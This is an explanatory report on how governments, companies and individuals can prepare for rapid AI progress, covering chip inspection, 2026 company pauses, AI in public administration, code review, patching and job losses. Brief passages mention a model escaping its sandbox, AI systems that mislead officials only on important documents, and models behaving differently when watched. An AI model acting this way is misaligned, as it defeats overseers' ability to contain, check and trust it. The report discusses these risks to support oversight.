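Inspectors would need to know where the advanced chips are and what companies use them for. Finding them is easier, because only a few companies can make such chips and large data centres use as much electricity as cities, though a country could still hide a smaller data centre. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check how companies use the chips. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the company would keep a detailed record of the training run. Inspectors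 would examine a sample of chips, check that the snapshots matched the record, and trace chip sales to make sure nobody had a secret stock.

Inspectors could check for forbidden training runs by examining a random sample of a company's chips rather than every chip. If the company used 1% of its chips for such a run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time, compared with about 26% for a sample of 30. Sampling would not help if the run took place in a data centre that inspectors didn't know about.

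Automated research is harder to detect than a large training run, because it consists partly of many small experiments and of models writing code, which looks much like ordinary customer use. Inspectors would have to read the work, and companies and governments fear that inspectors would leak it. Technology that verifies what a chip is doing without revealing the details could help, but somebody has to develop it and both sides have to trust it.

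Rivals also need a common measure before they can agree on thresholds. OpenAI proposes combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture improvements from letting a model reason step by step. InfoCom notes that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated them with internal code.

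People inside a company can see much that chip inspectors miss. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access to Anthropic's new models similar to what its employees have. But thezvi thinks the companies have not provided everything they promised, because full access would expose trade secrets and cause a lot of trouble. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement, which would require each government to admit the other's inspectors to some of its most valuable facilities.

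### What companies did alone in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 without a binding agreement.

| Company | Announced | What it paused or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Some training of its latest models before release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear whether it had ended by December |
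| Anthropic | November | The start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| Anthropic | November | General release of new frontier models | Until safeguards improve |
| Anthropic | November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's August pause came after a model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, says the company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, until 28 August. The September pause also came after security breaches, and Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that nobody outside the company knew whether it was over. Altman and Brockman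 say the pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. According to Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026), they cite it to show how hard such decisions are when a company does not know whether its rivals apply comparable standards.

Amodei says no incident caused Anthropic's delay. The delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the separate pause on general releases as an attempt to let safety measures keep up with development. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse of a new model, but it slows AI research only if the company also limits its own use of the model.

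These pauses show that a leading company will give up several weeks, which is a real sacrifice when a model leads Epoch AI's index for a median of about seven weeks. But it is far less than the extra year or two Amodei wants, and delaying one stage of work doesn't necessarily slow a company overall. When Amodei published his September essay, METR was inside Anthropic collecting the data that showed the company's models improving about twice as fast as before.

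Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit it to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company removed that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The prisoner's dilemma predicts this, since a company that pauses has the most to lose when a rival is close behind. The change makes the November delay harder to interpret, because Anthropic slowed down voluntarily and is free to speed up again.

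Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked much of Amodei's November essay but said people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it had supported would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now promises to make a stronger law one of his top priorities, so his critics can check whether he keeps that promise when the new Congress considers such a law.

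### AI inside government

Governments can try to respond faster instead of slowing AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Some of the slowness comes from reading and sorting, which AI does well.

The British government has tested whether AI can speed up its work. In 2025 its AI tool Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials also read every response, and the government reported that their results were nearly identical to Consult's. Later that year Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, after 22 hours of checks by experts.

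Evidence for general office assistants is weaker. In a trial in late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation and found no robust evidence that the time saved made staff more productive. The tools have improved a lot since then, but departments still need to measure whether using them speeds up decisions.

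AI could also help officials notice and understand changes. The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with its best human forecasters using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In October 2025 the forecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. If the trend continued in a straight line, models would catch up in late 2026. Good forecasts would help a ministry decide where to look first. They would be less useful for unprecedented events, because there are few similar cases to test the forecaster on.

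Institutions often take longer to reach agreement than to analyze a problem. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator in experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Participants wrote down their opinions, and the system drafted group statements, predicted how each person would rank them and chose one with broad support. It then used participants' criticisms to revise the statement. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided. Such a mediator could help a citizens' assembly or prepare diplomats for talks. But the participants had little to lose by agreeing, unlike governments that suspect each other of cheating.

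Taiwan has used such methods in lawmaking. In March 2024 its digital ministry invited a random sample of citizens to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used faked images of famous people. About 450 people took part in small online groups, AI helped summarise their views, and parliament passed a law against such fraud that July. AI was probably only part of the reason, since almost everyone disliked the advertisements and officials were already working on the problem.

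In the earlier invented example of a three-year response, AI might cut noticing and understanding from six months each to one month each and save three months of drafting, reducing the total from 36 months to 23. If a new generation of AI arrives every six months, almost four generations would then pass before the measure works, rather than six. Halving the pace of AI instead would reduce the number from six to three without any reform of government. Doing both would reduce it to about two.

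### Delays that serve a purpose

Some steps in the remaining 23 months shouldn't be shortened much. Translating a document or searching an archive can take an hour instead of a week without any loss. But in a consultation, the people affected by a rule need time to hear about it, understand it and organise a reply. An AI system could predict their replies, but they wouldn't have taken part themselves, and they might know something that isn't in the system's data.

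Public comments can also be fake, a problem that faster analysis doesn't solve. When the American communications regulator reviewed its rules on internet providers in 2017, it received about 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. AI makes convincing fakes easier to produce, so officials may need stronger identity checks, which could slow the process.

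Appeals can reveal faults that officials miss or ignore. From 2015, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim repayments from people who had received welfare. The scheme assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly across the year, which gave false results for anyone whose earnings varied, and officials no longer checked each case properly. Tribunal rulings from 2017 found the method unlawful, but the government continued until a court case in 2019. By then it had claimed unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people. A government that wants to respond faster should act on such rulings rather than restrict the right to appeal.

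Elections are slow because voters need to see how a policy turns out before they judge the people who chose it. Monthly elections would add little and might make governments even more reluctant to plan ahead. Governments could instead use AI to prepare several options before a crisis, so that legislators spend their time choosing between them. In an emergency, officials could act at once under a temporary order and hold a consultation before it expires. Courts would still need the power to suspend the order, because officials could otherwise use repeated emergencies to avoid slow procedures.

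### Tools that officials cannot check

Using AI to save time also creates a risk that officials will approve work they have not understood. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed a law on water meters before most councillors knew that ChatGPT had written it. That law was short enough for anyone to read and judge, but longer documents are harder to check. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for an AI-assisted report that contained invented references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the government found the errors.

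Officials can check an AI system's routine work by reading a random sample, as inspectors could with chips. This does not protect them against a system that works honestly on ordinary documents and misleads them on the few important ones. More capable systems might learn to do this, or someone at the supplier might set them up to do it. AI regulators also face a conflict of interest, because the best tools come from the companies they oversee. METR used Anthropic's models to analyse data for its assessment of Anthropic. A regulator could compare answers from rival suppliers' systems, though models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes.

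Testing takes time, which is one reason to build these tools before a crisis, even if later AI systems will do the work better. Staff can run a tool on old consultations and past emergencies, where they already know what officials missed, and learn when to distrust it. A department that first uses AI during a crisis has no such test results and may not have time to check anything.

Governments also need to be able to replace the models inside their tools. Recently, a new model has taken the lead about every seven weeks, so if a ministry takes 18 months to approve a model, about eleven others will have held the lead before it starts using it. An old model is good enough for sorting letters, but one that helps officials detect attacks or evaluate new AI systems may be useless by then. If approval were based on a standard set of tests, staff could run each new model through them in days, as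 long as someone kept the tests up to date.

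## What can organisations do?

Companies, hospitals and universities can buy a new AI tool in an afternoon, but they may need years to change how they train staff, check work and assign authority. The best evidence on how organisations adapt comes from software development, where AI has greatly increased the amount of code people write but has increased the amount of finished software much less. There is less evidence on which preparations work, and much of the advice rests only on expert opinion.

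### The productivity J-curve

A firm that adopts a powerful new technology often looks less productive at first and more productive later. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) attributes this to unmeasured investment. To use the technology well, a firm has to redesign its processes and train its staff. This work takes time away from ordinary production, but official statistics mostly don't count the results as output.

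When a firm reorganises its work around AI, its measured productivity can fall and then rise, roughly in the shape of a J. Suppose 100 employees make 100 units a month, and the firm moves ten of them to the reorganisation. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity falls by 10%. If the reorganisation is worth ten units a month, the firm is really producing as much as before. Later the ten return to production, and the new process lets all 100 employees make 120 units. Measured productivity is now 20% higher than at the start, but this overstates the improvement, because part of it is the return on the earlier reorganisation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American figures for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measures showed.

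In this model the dip is largely a measurement error, but firms can also suffer real losses. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied American manufacturers using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was common. Plants that used more AI were at first 1.33% less productive for each standard deviation of AI use. They also accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and cut jobs. A second method, designed to isolate cause and effect, gives a loss of about 44%, but only for plants whose adoption of AI depended on a shortage of AI skills. Early adopters that got through the dip later grew faster on average.

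Older plants lost the most. About half of their loss was associated with dropping management practices that had worked well. AI "isn't plug-and-play", McElheran told MIT Sloan, and established firms have particular trouble with the changes it requires. Her study is preliminary, and its growth figures cover only businesses that survived.

Changing tools often could make the dip last longer. If a firm needs nine months to reorganise around a tool but replaces it every six, it may never see the gains. It can reduce this risk by investing in things that outlast any one tool, such as well-organised data and a set of tests to run on each new model.

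### More agents, same earnings

Large companies have adopted AI agents quickly, but the share of companies that report higher earnings from AI has not grown. For *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June. Among those at companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said their company was scaling up its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of all respondents who said AI had added to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%, although 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

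The 37% figure counts respondents, not money, so the benefits may have grown even though it stayed flat. A company whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 3% would not change the figure. However, the share who reported "significant" value and credited AI with at least 5% of earnings also stayed at about 6%, so there is little sign that large gains are spreading.

Nearly three quarters of that successful 6% said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the J-curve, but it is weak evidence that redesign causes success. The group had only 92 members, who judged their own results, and successful companies may have more money for reorganising. McKinsey also sells advice on such projects. Tara Balakrishnan, a co-author of the survey, thinks the main limit is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change.

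### From writing to checking

Researchers can see where the gains from AI shrink in software development, because they can count output at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who used AI tools of every kind, from autocomplete to independent agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and saved 180% more sets of changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

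Releasing more apps may not have given users much. New apps appeared faster in most of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them.

The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people still have to review the code and prepare each release. This is the weak-link argument again, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between what one stage produces and the human effort at the next. If code (C) and human effort (H) matter equally and both start at 1, output is

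(½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. If the firm then adds 20% more human effort, the gain rises to 51%. In this simple case, once code is plentiful, a firm gains more from a few extra reviewers than from any amount of extra code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process inside a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for approval. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Over roughly the last year of that period, the monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3.

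The announcement itself had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% on starting to use AI, kept growing with use, and doubled after roughly nine months. When He and colleagues allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate fell to about 1.5 times. Two other methods, which compare users only with colleagues who had not yet started, give increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

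The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more active developers. The table below converts the reported percentages into approximate numbers for every 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
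| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code, but the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each handled about twice as many pull requests, and they approved more of them without comment. The company's target, merged pull requests, did not reflect any of these changes. To bring human review back to 89%, people would have to review about 31% more pull requests than they did in April 2026.

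The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. But that measure would miss undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain in five years. The results may also be unusually good because the company placed no limit on spending on AI tools. Its spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. When developers adopted AI, their output rose by 44% in newer codebases, but by only 12% in those from before 2022, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Hospitals and infrastructure operators that rely on old software would probably gain less.

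### The race to repair software

Slow checking is most dangerous when somebody is trying to exploit the delay, as attackers do with software security flaws. Google's researchers measure the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024. The estimate for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the fix.

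The average covers only flaws that attackers used, which are a minority, and a few that they exploited secretly for months can lower it. AI is probably not the main cause of the change, because 64 days of the 70-day drop had happened by 2024, when AI agents were still poor at finding flaws. AI could shorten the time further by helping attackers find more flaws before the software maker does.

Organisations take much longer to respond. Verizon's 2025 annual report on data breaches examined flaws in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that let staff connect from home. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of these flaws during the year, and took a median of 32 days. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), these devices are a favourite target of spies because they usually lack the software that detects attacks on ordinary computers.

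Combining the two figures gives a rough idea of what faster repairs can achieve, though the figures come from different sets of flaws. If attacks begin 7 days before a fix is released and an organisation installs it 32 days after release, attackers have 39 days. Installing the fix in half the time leaves them 23 days, and installing it at once still leaves 7. Fast installation could have stopped only the later groups that attacked SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in it before Microsoft released fixes in late July 2025, and that three more did so afterwards.

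Installing every fix immediately also carries risks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. An operator can install a fix on a few machines first and on the rest a day later, but only if somebody is authorised to approve it outside the monthly schedule. Until a fix exists, the operator needs other protections, such as keeping the computers that control pumps off the internet. Attackers can pass stolen access to others within 22 seconds, so staff need permission to disconnect a system without waiting for a meeting.

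AI companies could help by giving defenders a new model before the public gets it. Suppose software makers receive the model eight weeks early and need three weeks to find and fix a flaw. If organisations then take a median of 32 days to install the fix, about half of those that install it will have done so shortly before the public release, and the rest will still be exposed. The head start may also end sooner than planned, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Early access therefore helps most when organisations can install fixes quickly.

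### Who decides, and how often

Many organisations have not settled who makes decisions about AI. In *With AI models and use outpacing governance, committees need help*, McIntosh cites a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 staff at American universities and colleges by EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. It found that 94% used AI tools for work, but 46%, including 38% of executive leaders, knew of no policy on using them. More than half used tools their institution had not provided or approved.

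A legal commentary in National Law Review proposes that a firm name one senior person to answer for each highly autonomous AI system. That person would need the power to pause the system and enough knowledge to recognise when to do so. The proposal is modelled on financial regulation, which requires brokers to name the people who supervise their automated systems. The commentary gives no data on whether this prevents accidents, and financial firms have had serious ones. In 2012, faulty trading software lost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators found that 97 automatic emails had referred to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Naming someone is therefore useful only if warnings reach that person and the organisation allows them to act at once.

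Committees also need to hear between meetings about changes in AI. McIntosh gives the example of a university group that spends 14 months on a policy for assessing students, long enough for the leading model to change about nine times at the recent pace. He proposes that a named person or small team follow new models and how staff use them. They would have to tell the committee when certain conditions are met, and the committee would not need to deliberate faster. This is expert opinion from McIntosh, who works at RMIT University Vietnam and is also a Google AI fellow.

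Organisations can review different decisions on different schedules. A university could update its list of approved tools every month and its assessment policy once a year. If the list were updated yearly, a useful tool that appeared at a random time would wait six months on average for a decision, compared with about two weeks under monthly updates. A long wait gives staff more reason to use unapproved tools. The EDUCAUSE survey did not test whether shorter cycles reduce the use of unapproved tools.

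### Giving agents authority in stages

The National Law Review commentary also recommends increasing oversight with a system's autonomy. An organisation can apply this by giving an agent more authority only after it has done well with less. The table below shows how a water company might do it.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read and report | Point out unusual pressure readings |
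| 2 | Propose actions for a person to approve | Suggest closing a valve |
| 3 | Take actions that staff can easily undo | Reschedule routine maintenance |
| 4 | Act alone within fixed limits | Adjust a pump within a safe range |

A company can use statistics to roughly estimate how long a stage should last. If an agent completes 300 typical tasks without a serious error, the company can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious error. At 50 tasks per working day, 300 tasks take just over a week and 3,000 take 12 weeks. The count has to restart with each new model, because a new model can make different mistakes. A company that switched to every new leading model would never collect enough evidence for the riskier tasks. Instead, the company can change models often for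 reading and reporting, and keep an older, well-tested model for controlling pumps.

National Law Review warns that advanced models can behave differently when people are watching, so a good record is not enough. Fixed limits outside the model's control, such as a mechanical cap on pump speed, still protect the company if this happens.

Staged authority can fail if nobody has time for the checks. Most of the agent's proposals in stage 2 will be sensible, so a busy engineer may start approving them unread, as many reviewers in He and colleagues' study may have done. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much work people check and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. Companies should also decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer examine. This advice is based on what happened at one company,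 and nobody has tested whether it works.

### Working without the tool

Organisations also need a way to keep working when a system fails. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's new model Fable, and Anthropic had to take it offline three days after releasing it. Access later returned. McIntosh thinks that on the day the model went offline, most universities could not have said which courses and assessments depended on it, what staff could use instead, or how long a change would take. They could answer those questions with a simple list of systems and their replacements, which would take little effort to make.

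A written fallback may still fail if staff have never used it. In May 2021 criminals encrypted much of the computer network of Ireland's public health service, and hospitals had to go back to paper. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service needed about four months to restore almost all of its applications. An independent review found that the service had almost no written plans for recovering from an attack on this scale. This supports preparing and rehearsing a recovery, though one case can't show how much time rehearsal would have saved. In a useful exercise, a ward would work from paper for a day while technicians rebuilt one important system from backups, and staff would time both the paper work and the rebuild. Google Cloud describes the choice after a ransomware attack as paying or rebuilding, so an organisation that has never practised rebuilding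 will find it harder to refuse to pay.

Contracts can make it easier to switch suppliers. A hospital could require the right to export its data, notice before the supplier withdraws or replaces a model, and permission to run a competitor's system alongside the supplier's. It should also keep its own instructions and test cases, because the right to switch is of little use if the hospital can't tell whether the replacement works. The case for such contracts is based on common sense and incidents like Fable's suspension, not on a comparison of organisations with and without them.

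Staff may also lose some of the skill they have built up when an organisation changes supplier. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output grew with accumulated use of AI, and it kept rising after the company replaced its first main tool, Cursor, with Claude Code. Much of the skill therefore seems to carry over, at least between coding tools. A hospital could check whether this also holds for its records, or a water company for its pumps, by testing a second supplier on a few real tasks every few months.

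## What can individuals do?

A person preparing for rapid AI progress faces three separate problems: understanding the changes, keeping an income through them, and influencing them. A software developer, for example, may understand AI very well and still lose her job to it. People can improve their understanding fairly easily. Protecting an income is much harder, and most people can influence AI policy only by acting with others.

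### Future shock

The American writer Alvin Toffler introduced the phrase "future shock" in a 1965 article and made it famous with a 1970 book of the same name. He meant the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He hypothesized that change itself harms people, even when they welcome it.

Toffler relied partly on work by the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who gave each of 43 life events a score for how much adjustment it required. Marriage scored slightly higher than being fired. People with high totals fell ill only slightly more often. Among more than 2,500 American sailors, the correlation between recent life changes and later illness was about 0.12, so the scores explained 1% to 2% of the differences in illness. Vinokur and Selzer (1975) then separated good events from bad ones and found that distress was associated with the bad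 ones.

These results support the claim that people suffer when change makes them lose something, which is narrower than Toffler's claim. They give little reason to think that a new AI model every seven weeks makes people ill, but good reason to worry about people who lose their jobs to AI. Nobody has properly tested Toffler's larger idea that a whole society can become disoriented when technology speeds up.

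### Underestimating exponential growth

Psychologists have much better evidence for exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly compounding adds up. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this, two thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) found that showing more data points did not help either, which suggests that following every AI release may not give people a better sense of how fast AI is improving.

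Experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic gave more hopeful results. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies with Americans in late March 2020, when infections were rising fast. Participants tended to imagine this growth as a straight line. When the researchers told them how to avoid this mistake, they gave higher estimates of the growth and supported social distancing more strongly. The researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards, so it may not have lasted.

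Presenting exponential growth differently may work better than teaching people about it. Schonger and Sele (2020) found that most participants drastically underestimated how many infections a lockdown would prevent, but did better when the researchers described growth by its doubling time instead of its daily rate. Asking how much time a measure would gain also helped. For example, if 1,000 infections double every three days, there are a million after 30 days. If a lockdown stretches the doubling time to eight days, reaching a million takes 80 days, so the lockdown gains 50 days.

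The same method works for AI. If the length of task that a model can complete doubles every four months, it will be 64 times as long after two years. Anyone can calculate this on paper without taking a course on exponential technology, such as those Singularity University sells. But AI progress doesn't follow a fixed rule like the one given to participants in these experiments. People who have learned not to assume steady, linear growth can make the opposite mistake and project exponential growth long after it has levelled off. Working out what would follow if the trend continued, and also if it stopped next year, can help guard against both mistakes.

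### After a mass layoff

People who lose a long-held job in a mass layoff usually earn less for years. The classic study, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan, followed Pennsylvania workers who left a firm during a large cut in its workforce after at least six years there. Several years later, they were still earning less each year than similar workers who had kept their jobs, and the gap was about 25% of their former earnings. Their pay had begun to fall before they left, and even those who found work at similar firms lost a lot.

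Losing a job reduces earnings much more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter (2011) added up what American men lost over the 20 years after losing a job, giving less weight to later years. The total was equivalent to 1.4 years of their previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they lost the job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. If AI displaced many people at once, they would be looking for work when unemployment was high.

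Technology also makes the fall in earnings after job loss worse. Braxton and Taska (2023) used online job advertisements to measure how much the skills required in each occupation had changed, and attributed 45% of the fall to these changes. Workers lacked the skills that new jobs in their old occupation required, so they moved to occupations that paid less. This research covers earlier technologies, mostly computers and software. Nobody can yet say how people who lost their jobs to AI agents in 2026 will fare over ten years.

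### What retraining achieves

People can retrain, but ordinary programmes have a weak record in randomised trials, where chance decides who gets an offer of help. The largest recent American trial covered about 35,000 job seekers in the federal government's main training programme. After 30 months, people who could get money for training earned no more than those who got only advice and help with their job search. The trial probably understates what training can do, because many people without the offer found other ways to pay for a course.

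Sector-based programmes do much better. They train people for jobs in one industry, such as computer support or health care, and work closely with employers who are hiring. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of several such programmes and found that they raised earnings by between a little over 10% and more than a third, mainly by getting people into better-paid occupations. The gains often lasted for years. However, the programmes served mostly low-paid or young people and screened applicants carefully. In one group of programmes, only about one applicant in five passed. A 50-year-old accountant who loses a well-paid job has more income to replace, and these trials provide little evidence about her chances.

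For workers like her, the best evidence comes from a study that is close to a randomised trial. Benjamin Hyman studied Americans who had lost jobs to foreign competition and applied for a programme that pays for long courses. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so luck partly determined who got in. Those who got in earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage shrank to nothing by the end of the decade.

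### A skill that may not last

AI could make the advantage disappear much sooner, perhaps before the course ends. Suppose a worker can take a two-year course that costs $50,000 in fees and lost pay and then raises her pay by $10,000 a year for 20 years. A six-month course costs $10,000 and raises her pay by $5,000 a year. Each year there is a chance h that AI automates the new skill and wipes out the whole increase. After a course of L years, the expected number of years at higher pay is

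(1 − h)ᴸ × [(1 − h) + (1 − h)² + … + (1 − h)²⁰].

The first factor is the chance that the skill will still have value when the course ends. The table shows the expected gain from each course minus its cost.

| Yearly chance of automation | Two-year course | Six-month course |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150,000 | $90,000 |
| 5% | $60,000 | $49,000 |
| 10% | $14,000 | $27,500 |
| 20% | −$25,000 | $8,000 |

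The long course is better in a stable world, but the short one is better at a 10% chance of automation, and the long course loses money above about 12%. At a 20% chance, more than a third of students on the long course would finish with a skill that AI had already taken over. A real student could limit the loss by dropping out when she saw this coming. If she has already lost her old job, she gives up less pay by studying, so both courses become more attractive.

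Nobody knows the value of h for most occupations. This uncertainty favours courses that students take in stages, with a useful qualification at the end of each. It also favours training that an employer pays for, because the employer then bears some of the risk.

### Young workers in 2026

Young people have the clearest reason to worry about which skills will last. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen updated *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, their analysis of payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore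 about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The gap grew mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy and describe their results as early indicators, not proof that AI is the cause.

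Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring, since managers find it harder to train and supervise beginners from a distance. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from four English-speaking countries. It found that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home, with a rank correlation of 0.77. On its own, each kind of exposure predicts a drop of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis includes both, the effect of remote work remains and that of AI mostly disappears. The timing also fits remote work, since the decline began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out. But as that title suggests, remote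 work may have turned junior jobs into packages of digital tasks that AI could later take over, in which case both explanations are partly right.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation by applying Lambert and Schindler's measure to their own data. Adjusting for remote work reduced the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI only from about 18 percentage points to 15. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation with degrees alone halved the gap to 9. Adjusting for both, along with exposure to interest rates, left a gap of 8 points, which chance could explain. AI could still be a cause, because it may harm graduates by doing what they learned at university. The studies also differ in what they measure. Lambert and Schindler look at the mix of junior and senior hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll study counts jobs until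 mid-2026, when AI agents were far more capable.

Unemployment figures are less worrying. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no spike in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) gives their unemployment rate as 7.3%, compared with 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

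All of this can be true, because a graduate who hoped to become a programmer but works in a shop is missing from the programming payroll without being unemployed. Unemployment among young graduates had also risen before the years that Fairlie and Wu compare. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel et al., 2026) estimates, in what it calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that remote work explains 64% of the increase between 2017–19 and 2022–24. A young person choosing a career in late 2026 should probably expect fewer openings in highly exposed occupations, without assuming that AI caused the whole decline or that a degree has become useless.

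### The usual advice

Common advice is to learn to use AI, build up savings, choose work that AI complements, and look after friendships and health. None of it is bad, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot.

Learning to use AI helps people get hired and get more done. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), 35% of entry-level job advertisements ask for AI skills. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents, found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems they solved per hour by about 15%, with larger gains for beginners. But young customer-service workers are among those whose job prospects have worsened since 2022. An employee who becomes more productive may still lose their job if the employer then needs fewer people. Learning AI is most useful for keeping a job while other people haven't learned it.

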